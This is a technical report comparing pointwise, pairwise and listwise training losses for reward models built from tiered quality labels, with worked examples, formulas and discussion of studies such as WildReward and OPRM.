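# Training reward models from tiered quality labels: pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses compared

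## Reward models and tiered quality labels

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that estimates how good the answer is, a judgement nobody knows how to write as a formula. Developers use this number as the training signal for another model. Reward models are used mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. Next they collect people's preferences among answers and train a reward model on them. Finally they have the language model answer many prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this language model the policy.

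A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a score instead of predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). An added layer converts the network's internal state at the last token of the answer into this score, which is a single number. The score has no natural unit, so a 3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores or with the labels used in training.

Quality labels often take the form of ordered tiers, with a person or a program rating a single answer as superior, average or bad. Developers can use these labels to train a reward model in three ways. They can train it to predict each answer's tier, to rank the better of two answers above the worse, or to rank all the answers to a prompt at once. All three methods use the same labels and produce the same kind of model, but they differ in the training loss, the measure of the model's errors that training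 reduces. Researchers still disagree about which loss produces the most useful reward model.

### How a score trains a policy

For each answer the policy produces, the training algorithm computes the change in the policy's parameters that would make that answer more likely, then multiplies the change by a number. A positive number makes the answer more likely, a negative number makes it less likely, and a larger magnitude makes the change larger. The number is usually the advantage, which is the answer's reward minus a baseline. Without a baseline, if the reward model's scores were all positive, each update would make its answer more likely, even if the answer was bad.

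Algorithms differ in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of the early RLHF work on chatbots, uses an additional network called the value function, which predicts from the text so far how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually arrives minus this prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without the extra network. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline:

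$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. If four answers earn rewards of 5, 3, 3 and 1, the average is 3 and the advantages are 2, 0, 0 and −2. Rewards of 105, 103, 103 and 101 would give the same advantages.

This formula leaves out a step in standard GRPO, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division turns advantages of 2, 0, 0 and −2 into roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Rewards of 3.2, 3, 3 and 2.8 would produce the same result, although the gaps between them are ten times smaller. Lambert describes a drawback to each choice. Dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the group's rewards hardly vary. Not dividing gives less weight to prompts that only one or two answers get right, which may be the hardest prompts and the ones the model could learn most from.

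### Where tier labels come from

The most direct way to get tiered quality labels is to have people rate answers on a scale. Lambert gives a typical scale, from 5 for an excellent answer ("correct, clear, and notably helpful") down to 1 for an answer that is incorrect or unhelpful. But human judgement is expensive, and Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data, delivered over several weeks, at about $500,000.

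Many developers therefore use a language model as the judge. One prompt in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) calls for a brief explanation and then a score from 1 to 10. Other judges assign tiers directly. The one in the *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) sorts a recommendation system's output into three tiers.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller ones. *Rubricon* (2026) defines a rubric as a set of pass-or-fail criteria, each with a weight. A verifier model checks the answer against every criterion, and the results combine into one normalized score. For the question of why the Moon always shows the same face to the Earth, a rubric might give a weight of 5 to stating that the Moon turns on its axis once per orbit, 3 to explaining that the Earth's gravity slowed its spin to that rate, and 2 to being clear to a lay reader. An answer that meets the first and third criteria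 but never mentions gravity would score 0.7. Turning the score into a tier label also takes judgement, because somebody has to choose the cutoffs, such as 0.8 and 0.4.

Users also supply labels, mostly without meaning to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta logged whether users of its social chatbots gave a thumbs-up, reacted with a heart or continued the conversation within ten minutes. Each of these signals amounts to a two-tier label. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derived finer tiers from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. An AI classifier sorted the messages by level of satisfaction and marked the doubtful ones neutral. The researchers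 recovered some positive cases from the neutral messages and discarded the remaining neutral messages, which left about 186,000 answers in four tiers: explicit rejection, error correction, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction.

Labels of this sort reflect users' motives as well as the quality of the answer. A user may scold a chatbot for correctly refusing a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected only about 572 such cases in a large dataset. When they trained their smaller model without the corrections, it learned to mark refusals down, and its accuracy on test items where refusal was the right answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

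Finally, developers can create the tiers themselves by deliberately producing worse answers. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, includes a prompt that has a model make an answer worse one flaw at a time. The model is told which flaws the answer already has and must add a new kind, such as a wrong date, a contradiction or a missing part. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, built five tiers of explanation, called gold, good, fair, poor and nonsense. People wrote the gold explanations. Templates produced the other four, whose order was set by design rather than by human judges. The resulting labels are clean, but the tiers may be too easy to tell apart. In one example, the nonsense explanation of why a man playing guitar on stage is a musician is about penguin migration. A model that can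 rank that explanation last may still struggle to rank two honest attempts of unequal quality.

### A tier is not a graded comparison

Some datasets have ordered labels that resemble tiers, but each label applies to a pair of answers rather than a single one. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators read two answers side by side and recorded whether one was "much better" or "slightly better" than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction by modeling a graded comparison as evidence about the difference between two scores, $r(x,y) - r(x,y')$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ and $y'$ are the answers. A tier label is instead evidence about $r(x,y)$ alone.

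Ratings and comparisons are easy to confuse in a data file because both are stored as integers. For example, a 4 on Lambert's rating scale means that the answer is good, while a 4 on his five-point comparison scale means that answer B is better than answer A.

Tier labels and graded comparisons each give information that the other lacks. Tier labels show which of two answers is better whenever the tiers differ, and they also indicate how good each answer is. A comparison label such as "much better" doesn't indicate whether the preferred answer is excellent or only less bad than the other, but it can record a slight preference between two excellent answers that would get the same tier label. Methods for graded comparisons therefore can't be applied to tier labels without further assumptions.

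### Six answers to one prompt

Suppose that the Moon question has six answers, two in each of the tiers S (superior), A (average) and B (bad).

| Answer | Tier | Content |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | S | One turn per orbit, and gravity as the cause |
| $s_2$ | S | The same explanation, with an everyday comparison |
| $a_1$ | A | One turn per orbit, but no cause |
| $a_2$ | A | One turn per orbit, then a detour through the Moon's phases |
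| $b_1$ | B | The claim that the Moon does not rotate |
| $b_2$ | B | A description of eclipses |

A pointwise loss on six labeled answers has six terms, each comparing one answer's score with that answer's tier. No term depends on the other five answers, so the loss would work the same way if each answer were to a different question.

Six answers form fifteen pairs, but a pairwise loss uses only twelve, because the labels do not rank answers within a tier. The twelve are four pairs each of S against A, S against B and A against B. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other, and the loss is computed from that probability. The basic form of the loss does not account for the size of the gap between tiers, so $s_1$ against $b_1$ and $a_1$ against $b_1$ both count as a win. Some developers use fewer pairs.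 Lambert describes a common recipe, familiar from the UltraFeedback dataset, that matches the highest-rated answer with one randomly chosen lower-rated answer, which here would keep one of the twelve comparisons.

A listwise loss uses a single object, the ordered partition

$$\{s_1, s_2\} \succ \{a_1, a_2\} \succ \{b_1, b_2\}$$

and computes the loss jointly from the scores of several answers. A partition is less than a full ranking. Six answers can stand in 720 different orders, and eight of them agree with the tiers, since each tier allows two internal orders. A listwise loss that expects a complete ranking would have to break the ties somehow or treat them as ties.

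The families also differ in which data they can use. If all six answers had been in tier S, the pointwise loss would still have six labels, but the pairwise loss would have no pairs and the partition would have only one block. The same limit applies in practice to the WildChat labels, because each belongs to one answer in one conversation, normally with no second answer to the same prompt. Peng and colleagues trained on these labels without any pairs.

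### Two senses of "pointwise"

The names of the three families come from information retrieval, where a search engine ranks documents for a query. *From Noise to Order* (2026), a paper from that field, describes pointwise training as predicting the label for one query and document, and pairwise training as reducing the number of document pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, apply the words to reward models in the same way, as does *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), which discusses several methods that build pairs from numerical ratings. In this usage the words refer to the loss, and this report follows it with one exception. Xiao and Zhu also call a loss listwise if it averages the pairwise terms over every pair in a list, but this report counts such a loss as pairwise because each term still contains only two scores.

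Elsewhere "pointwise" describes what a model reads. Nie and colleagues trained two models on preferences between pairs of answers. Their "pairwise" model reads both answers together and decides which is better. Their "pointwise" model reads one answer at a time and returns a score, but its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $y_c$ the preferred answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This is the standard Bradley-Terry loss, as pairwise as a loss can be. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise sorts reward models by their output, and *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) puts both senses into one description: a Bradley-Terry model trains on pairs and outputs its scores "pointwisely".

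The ambiguity of "pointwise" can mislead readers. Meta used its "pointwise" model to guide reinforcement learning, but it trained that model entirely on pairs, so this use isn't evidence in favor of pointwise losses. Every reward model, in the sense used here, scores one answer at a time after training, whichever loss it was trained with.

"Listwise" can likewise refer to either a training loss or a way of querying a trained model. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* includes a prompt for "listwise ranking", which shows a judge several answers together. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), listwise evaluation means that the judge picks the best of four. Neither of these involves a listwise loss, and a judge that ranks a whole list could still supply the labels for pointwise training.

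### What the benchmarks measure

*RewardBench* (2024) tests whether a reward model scores a chosen answer above a rejected one on prompts from chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), mostly requires the model to pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing earns 25%. Only its Ties subset also measures the size of the gaps between scores. This kind of accuracy depends on the order of the scores within a prompt. A reward model can be accurate in this sense and still train a poor policy, a discrepancy that *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the "proxy gap".

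## The case for scoring each answer alone

Pointwise training needs only an answer and its label. It can use all of a million rated answers to a million different prompts, while a pairwise loss in its usual form could use none of them. Feedback from deployed chatbots is mostly about single answers, and it comes from many people. Peng and colleagues compared WildChat datasets of equal size that differed tenfold in the number of users, and the reward models trained on data from more users were consistently better.

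Pointwise scores also keep an absolute meaning. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for that prompt doesn't change the loss, a property called shift invariance. A reward model could therefore score one answer 2 and an equally good answer to another prompt 102 without increasing the loss. A pointwise loss ties each score to a label. If B, A and S count as 1, 2 and 3, a score near 3 indicates a superior answer, regardless of the prompt or the policy's other answers.

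An absolute scale lets a developer set a fixed acceptance threshold. This matters for best-of-N sampling, in which the policy generates N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward model score. If all N are bad, the user gets the least bad one. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) reports experiments in which the number of unacceptable answers that got through more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. A system with a threshold can withhold an answer that scores too low and pass the question to a person.

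Tier labels are not the only way to get a threshold, though. Rho and Lee let annotators reject every answer on offer and gave this "outside option" a fixed score of zero. The probability of choosing answer $i$ from $J$ answers is then

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's score and the 1 in the denominator stands for rejection. A positive score means that the answer is acceptable. With this threshold, the system let through 70% fewer unacceptable answers than ordinary best-of-N. So what a threshold requires is some fixed reference point in the labels. Tier labels have one built in, while ordinary comparisons need an extra question to the annotator.

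Two other common arguments for pointwise methods concern the labels or the use of the model more than the loss. The first is that absolute scores seem harder to manipulate when the judge is a language model. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied answers containing irrelevant features that the judge favors. These features flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. This is a good reason to collect tier labels from an AI judge, but a developer could still turn those labels into pairs afterwards.

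The other argument is that scoring answers one at a time takes less computation. A judge that compares answers in pairs needs on the order of $n^2$ comparisons to rate $n$ answers fully, while one that scores them singly needs only $n$ evaluations. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *IRPM* for a reward model that writes a critique of a single answer and then scores it. But they trained that model on pairs, partly because ratings of single answers cost more to collect at scale than preferences do. The saving in computation comes from scoring answers singly after training, which a Bradley-Terry reward model also does.

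### Three pointwise losses

The simplest pointwise loss is squared error. With $t$ as the tier number of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it is

$$L = \big(r(x,y) - t\big)^2$$

Numbering the tiers 1, 2 and 3 makes the gap between B and A equal to the gap between A and S, but the labels contain no evidence that these gaps are equal. If annotators reserve B for dangerous falsehoods and separate A from S on style alone, 1, 9 and 10 would be a better choice. Training on those numbers would produce a different model, even though the order is the same. Squared error also averages over disagreement, so an answer that half the annotators call S and half call B gets the same target score, 2, as an answer that everyone calls A. This averaging can also compress the scores of answers the model is unsure about.

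A model that predicts labels well will also rank well. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that lowering the pointwise squared error lowers an upper bound on the error in pairwise comparisons. If every score lies within 0.4 of its true value, the difference between two scores is off by at most 0.8, so two answers a full tier apart can't come out in the wrong order. The guarantee is weak for answers of nearly equal quality, because small errors can reverse their order.

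Classification drops the assumption that tiers are equally spaced. The model gives each tier a probability $p_k$, and the loss is $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the correct tier. But this loss also ignores the order of the tiers. For an S answer, a model that puts 0.2 on S and 0.8 on A incurs the same loss as one that puts 0.2 on S and 0.8 on B. A classifier also outputs a probability for each tier, while reinforcement learning needs a single reward. The usual remedy is to take the expected tier number, $\sum_k k\,p_k$, which assumes equal spacing again.

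Ordinal regression keeps the order without fixing the spacing. The model produces one score, and training also learns a set of thresholds that cut the score line into tiers. For $K$ tiers there are $K-1$ thresholds, $\zeta_1 < \dots < \zeta_{K-1}$, and

$$P(t > k \mid x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - \zeta_k\big)$$

is the probability that the answer belongs above tier $k$. Afsharrad and colleagues use the same device for graded comparisons, where the thresholds cut up the difference between two scores. They object to setting such values by hand because the choice is arbitrary. If annotators use tier A for a wide range of answers, the thresholds on either side of it can move apart to fit.

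Adding the same constant to every score and threshold leaves this loss unchanged, so the zero point is still arbitrary. But all prompts share the same thresholds, so the scores for one prompt can't shift relative to those for another without raising the loss, as they can under Bradley-Terry.

### One answer through the ordinal loss

Take $a_1$, the answer to the Moon question that mentions one turn per orbit but gives no cause. Its label is A. Suppose that its current score is 1, that the threshold between B and A is at −1, and that the threshold between A and S is at 2. The model's two probabilities are

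$$P(\text{above B}) = \sigma(1+1) \approx 0.881, \qquad P(\text{above A}) = \sigma(1-2) \approx 0.269$$

Subtraction gives the probability of each tier: 0.119 for B, 0.612 for A and 0.269 for S.

One common form of the ordinal loss treats each threshold as a yes-or-no question and adds up the errors. For a label of A, the answer is above B but not above A, so the loss is

$$-\ln 0.881 - \ln(1 - 0.269) \approx 0.127 + 0.313 = 0.440$$

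The other two labels would have produced larger losses.

| Label | Loss | Slope of the loss with respect to the score | Effect of training on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.440 | +1.150 | Strong push down |
| A | 0.440 | +0.150 | Slight push down |
| S | 1.440 | −0.850 | Strong push up |

For an answer labelled A, the gradient on the score is zero at 0.5, halfway between the thresholds. The label also moves the lower threshold down and the upper one up, which widens the region for tier A. For an answer labelled S, the loss keeps falling as the score rises, whereas squared error would start to rise again once the score passed 3.

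To get a reward on the tier scale, a developer can add the probabilities to the lowest tier number. Here that gives $1 + 0.881 + 0.269 = 2.15$, slightly above an average answer.

### WildReward

Peng and colleagues used this form of the loss to train WildReward, a pair of reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters built on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They numbered their four tiers of user feedback from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and minimized

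$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{1}(t>k)\log P(t>k) + \mathbb{1}(t\le k)\log\big(1-P(t>k)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is $1 + \sum_{k} P(t>k)$, the expected label. Peng and colleagues chose ordinal regression partly because it doesn't assume uniform intervals between the categories. Their reward formula does assume them, however, since crossing any of the three boundaries is worth one point.

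WildReward had mixed results against eight published reward models, some of them with 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, its 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0%, lower than seven of the eight. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a polished style can disguise a wrong answer, it scored 69.7%, against 62.8% for the best competitor. It also led narrowly on the PPE benchmark's test of correctness, with 65.6% against 64.4%, but trailed the best model on JudgeBench, with 66.0% against 70.2%. These results are impressive given that no annotator was paid to write the labels. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the competitors differed from WildReward in their training data and in the language models they started from.

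Their test of whether scores have an absolute meaning bears more directly on the case for pointwise training. They took 948 held-out WildChat answers, each with a positive or negative reaction from its user. They then measured how often a positively received answer outscored a negatively received one *across all prompts*. WildReward did much better than the other models. But the test labels came from the same site as the training labels and from nearly the same procedure, so WildReward had already learned what pleases and annoys these users, which probably explains some of its lead.

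WildReward also did better than the reward model ArmoRM in two comparisons. When Peng and colleagues converted score gaps into confidence levels, WildReward's confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on average, against 8.8 for ArmoRM. They then used each reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reinforcement learning step. Llama wrote eight answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. Llama's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM.

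Neither comparison does much to distinguish pointwise from pairwise training. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) lists ArmoRM among the regression reward models, so both sides of the comparison have a pointwise element. This use of DPO depends only on which of eight answers scores highest and which lowest, so adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would not affect it.

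### A distribution over ratings

WildReward predicts one of four labels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which assigns probabilities to nine ratings and can learn from comparisons as well as tiers.

OPRM takes a single answer and instructions to rate it from 1 to 9. Like any ordinary language model, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chen and colleagues take the probabilities of the nine digits and rescale them to sum to 1, which gives a distribution $p(s \mid x,y)$ over ratings without an added scoring layer. In use, the reward is the average rating under this distribution. Using the most likely digit instead produced many ties and cut performance by 8.7% to 17.5%.

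Training uses pairs. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the model's probability of the correct preference is the chance that a rating drawn for $y_c$ exceeds one drawn independently for $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sum_{s_c=1}^{9} p(s_c \mid x,y_c)\sum_{s_r < s_c} p(s_r \mid x,y_r)$$

Suppose the preferred answer has probability 0.2 on a rating of 5 and 0.8 on 7, while the rejected answer has 0.5 on 5 and 0.5 on 6. A draw of 7 always wins and a draw of 5 never does, so the preferred answer gets the higher rating with probability 0.8, and the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. Moving both distributions up by one rating would give the same loss. The digits have some absolute meaning for the model because the instructions describe 1–3 as bad and 7–9 as good, but the comparisons alone don't enforce that meaning.

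Region Flooding Tuning is the method Chen and colleagues use to enforce it with tier labels. They assign ratings 1–3 to bad answers, 4–6 to normal ones and 7–9 to good ones. In a first version, they counted only the probability that fell in the correct regions. For a good answer paired with a bad one, the formula becomes

$$P = P(s_c \in \{7,8,9\}) \times P(s_r \in \{1,2,3\})$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits into two classification losses, one for each answer. For pairs from different tiers, this version is effectively pointwise. It also doesn't reward rating a good answer 9 rather than 7. The "flooding" step fixes this by enlarging the set of rewarded rating combinations from a square to a triangle, so that raising the better answer's rating or lowering the worse one's reduces the loss again. Without that step, accuracy on PPE's correctness test fell by 1.0% to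 2.9%.

The finished method uses pointwise labels inside a pairwise loss. It still needs pairs, but it can mix pairs with and without tier labels.

Chen and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with and without tier labels. Adding the labels changed the average score over four benchmarks by between −0.3 and +0.7 points. When they excluded RewardBench because its test data may have leaked into training sets, the gains were between 0.3 and 1.0 points. The clearest improvement was 1.1 to 2.1 points on PPE's correctness test. Chen and colleagues suspect the labels were noisy. They had GPT-4o rate the answers and divided its average ratings into three tiers, and they could check the results against known solutions only in areas such as mathematics and coding.

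The labels had a more visible effect on the scale itself. Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. Plain OPRM with 32 billion parameters mostly scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below. After training with tier labels, it scored the good ones largely between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. This wider separation is more useful to a developer who wants an acceptance threshold than a fraction of a point on a ranking benchmark. The exact boundaries hardly mattered, since a version with ratings from 0 to 9 and uneven regions averaged 73.8, against 73.9 for the standard one.

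A second experiment used cleaner labels, from six human experts who rated role-playing dialogues. It also included a Bradley-Terry baseline with access to the same tiers. Chen and colleagues call this baseline Bradley-Terry "with margin", but the margin multiplies the loss:

$$L = -m \cdot \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $m$ is 1 for two answers in the same tier, 3 for answers in adjacent tiers, and 10 for a good answer paired with a bad one. It gives more weight to pairs whose tiers are further apart but doesn't require their scores to differ by any particular amount. The figures below are averages of four measures, including how often the top-scoring answer to a question was a good one.

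| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | Trained on role-play data | Trained on role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by tier gap | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Tier labels improved OPRM by 1.1 and 2.1 points. Using them only to weight each pair improved Bradley-Terry by 0.7 and 1.6 points, so a purely pairwise loss gained most of their benefit for ranking.

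### Is order enough?

The arguments so far rest on the absolute meaning of scores. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defended pointwise training on nearly opposite grounds: absolute values don't matter, and neither do the probabilities that Bradley-Terry works so hard to fit. A reward model $\hat r$ serves to pick out better answers, so it needs only to put any two answers in the same order as the true reward $r$:

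$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

Sun and colleagues call this order consistency. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies it. They also prove that Bradley-Terry, given enough comparisons, recovers the true reward up to a constant. They don't dispute that the Bradley-Terry loss works, but they claim it is unnecessary.

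Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary classifier. They split each comparison into two independent examples, the winner with label 1 and the loser with label 0, and the classifier learns to predict the label from one answer at a time. Its logit (the output before conversion to a probability) is the reward. If the classifier labels both answers correctly, it also puts them in the right order, so the rate of misordered pairs can't exceed the sum of the error rates on winners and losers. By this argument, the logits rank answers even when the labels have only two values, so Peng and colleagues go too far when they dismiss binary classifiers of user satisfaction for not capturing rankings.

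Order consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling, which only picks the highest-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning with a group average as the baseline also depends on the gaps between rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 give advantages of −1, 0 and 1. Raising the top reward to 9 preserves the order but changes the advantages to −3, −2 and 5, so the policy now learns to avoid the middle answer.

Sun and colleagues tested the classifier in more than 12,000 training runs. The answers came from three Gemma and Llama 3 models and a fine-tuned version of each, on two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing reward model labelled the comparisons, with adjustable noise. The new reward models were small and worked from fixed numerical summaries of the text. Sun and colleagues judged each one by the answer it picked as the best of 500. Classifiers generally beat Bradley-Terry,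 and their lead held from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. They also held up better as the labels' error rate rose toward 38%, but Bradley-Terry was ahead when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

The same study tried comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers to one prompt from one model are often about equally good, so the annotator's choice between them is close to random. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, and Sun and colleagues proved that under fairly general assumptions this leads to more accurate labels. In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt were similar, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst. Cross-prompt pairs also make scores comparable across prompts, which same-prompt pairs do not. But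 the simulated annotator already rated every answer on one scale, and a person asked whether a poem is better than a tax calculation may not have such a scale.

Later work on full-sized reward models has given mixed support to pointwise losses. Chen and colleagues trained two plain classifiers on the same tier labels as their 32-billion-parameter OPRM, which averaged 73.9. Scoring answers by their most likely tier gave 54.3, probably largely because of ties, since three tiers allow only three scores. Using the expected value of the tiers gave 70.6. When they replaced OPRM's loss with Bradley-Terry, performance fell by only 1.1% to 2.1%, which would put Bradley-Terry slightly ahead of the better classifier. One likely reason is that a tier classifier learns nothing from a preference between two answers in the same tier.

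Ahrabian and colleagues, by contrast, found that squared error did much better. They trained 40 language models as reward models in two ways, with squared error on ratings of single answers and with Bradley-Terry on preferences between the same answers. On RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2 with squared error and 68.7 with Bradley-Terry, and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 86.5 and 76.1. But the training differed in more than the loss. The squared-error models learned from ratings of several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and went through the data twice, while the Bradley-Terry models learned from one preference per pair and went through the data once. Ahrabian and colleagues also chose the weights for combining the attributes by testing them on preference pairs. Several of the Bradley-Terry models scored below 60 on a test where guessing earns 50, which looks more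 like insufficient training than a limit of the loss. HelpSteer2-Preference had found the two approaches about equal at around 70 billion parameters.

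## The case for comparing answers in pairs

A pairwise loss uses only the fact that one answer is better than another, and people can often agree on that without agreeing on what counts as good. Two annotators may disagree about whether $a_1$, the Moon answer that gives no cause, belongs in tier A or tier B, but both prefer $s_1$. Comparisons also tend to cancel out an annotator's strictness. If a strict annotator moves the S answers down to A and the A answers down to B, squared error has the wrong target for four of the six answers. Every pair built from those labels is still correct, although the four pairs between the original A and B answers are lost because all of those answers are now labelled B.

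*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a pairwise loss to avoid "unreliable prompt-based absolute scoring". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the popularity of comparisons to their simplicity and their natural fit with probability models of choice. Pairs are also easy to assemble, since two answers to a prompt are enough.

Comparisons also have errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that reasonable annotators disagree and that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong. Tripathi and colleagues found that irrelevant features flipped far more of AI judges' comparisons than their absolute scores, so the advantage of comparing can reverse when the judge is an AI. A developer who turns existing tier labels into pairs gets only part of the benefit. The conversion removes differences in strictness between annotators,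 but they never looked at the two answers side by side.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a positive strength $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its score, and assumes that its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. For a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ with scores $r_c$ and $r_r$,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c}+e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c-r_r)$$

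Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{r_c}$ gives the second. A score difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 2 means about 7.4 to 1.

Training looks for the scores that make the observed preferences most probable. If the $N$ comparisons are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

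$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log\sigma\big(r(x_n,y_{c,n})-r(x_n,y_{r,n})\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the pairwise loss as logistic regression on reward differences. If $d$ is the better answer's score minus the worse answer's, the gradient of the loss with respect to $d$ has size $1-\sigma(d)$, which is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.119 when the better answer leads by 2, and 0.881 when it trails by 2. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore have little influence on training.

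*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the model, all of which real data may violate: preferences are transitive, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and comparisons are independent of one another. Pairs made from tier labels are always transitive, because S above A and A above B implies S above B. But they aren't independent, since the twelve pairs in the Moon example come from only six labels. If an annotator had put $s_1$ in tier B by mistake, the conversion would produce eleven pairs, three of which would wrongly rank $s_2$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ above $s_1$. A pointwise loss would have one wrong target out of six.

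### From tiers to pairs

The tiers in the Moon example give twelve pairs, and each counts equally, whatever the gap between its tiers. Using all twelve still recovers some information about the size of the gap. Suppose all six scores start equal, so every pair pushes its two scores apart with a force of 0.5. Each S answer wins four comparisons and gets a total push of +2. Each A answer wins two and loses two, for a total of 0, and each B answer loses four, for a total of −2. S and B therefore start to separate twice as fast as S and A. This effect depends on having answers in between, which a prompt with only one S answer and one B answer lacks, so ignoring the gap matters more in recipes that keep a single pair per prompt.

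A reward model can also infer some gap sizes by generalizing across pairs. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) trained small Bradley-Terry models on just 50 comparisons each, in simulations where they knew every item's true quality. The gaps between the models' scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with the true gaps.

Prompts with many answers need some care, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. Lambert describes how OpenAI handled this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, where annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Shuffling all the resulting pairs into the training data made the reward model overfit, since pairs from one prompt share the same answers. OpenAI instead kept the pairs from each prompt together and averaged their losses. For tier labels, with $t_i$ as the tier of answer $i$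 and $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of pairs from different tiers, the averaged loss is

$$L_x = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{i,j\,:\,t_i>t_j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

For the Moon question, $|\mathcal{P}|$ is 12. Without the division by $|\mathcal{P}|$, this is the RankNet loss, which Microsoft researchers introduced for web search in 2005. RankNet is often written with the term $\log(1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)})$, which equals $-\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, so if RankNet beats Bradley-Terry in an experiment, the cause must be the choice of pairs, their weighting or some other part of the training.

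Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the conversion in *LexReward*. They scored answers to Chinese legal questions against rubrics for style, legal content and reasoning, then paired high-scoring answers with medium ones, and medium ones with much lower ones. They also paired the best answer with the next best in the high range, a distinction that a plain tier conversion would drop. They then trained a Bradley-Terry model for each of the three dimensions.

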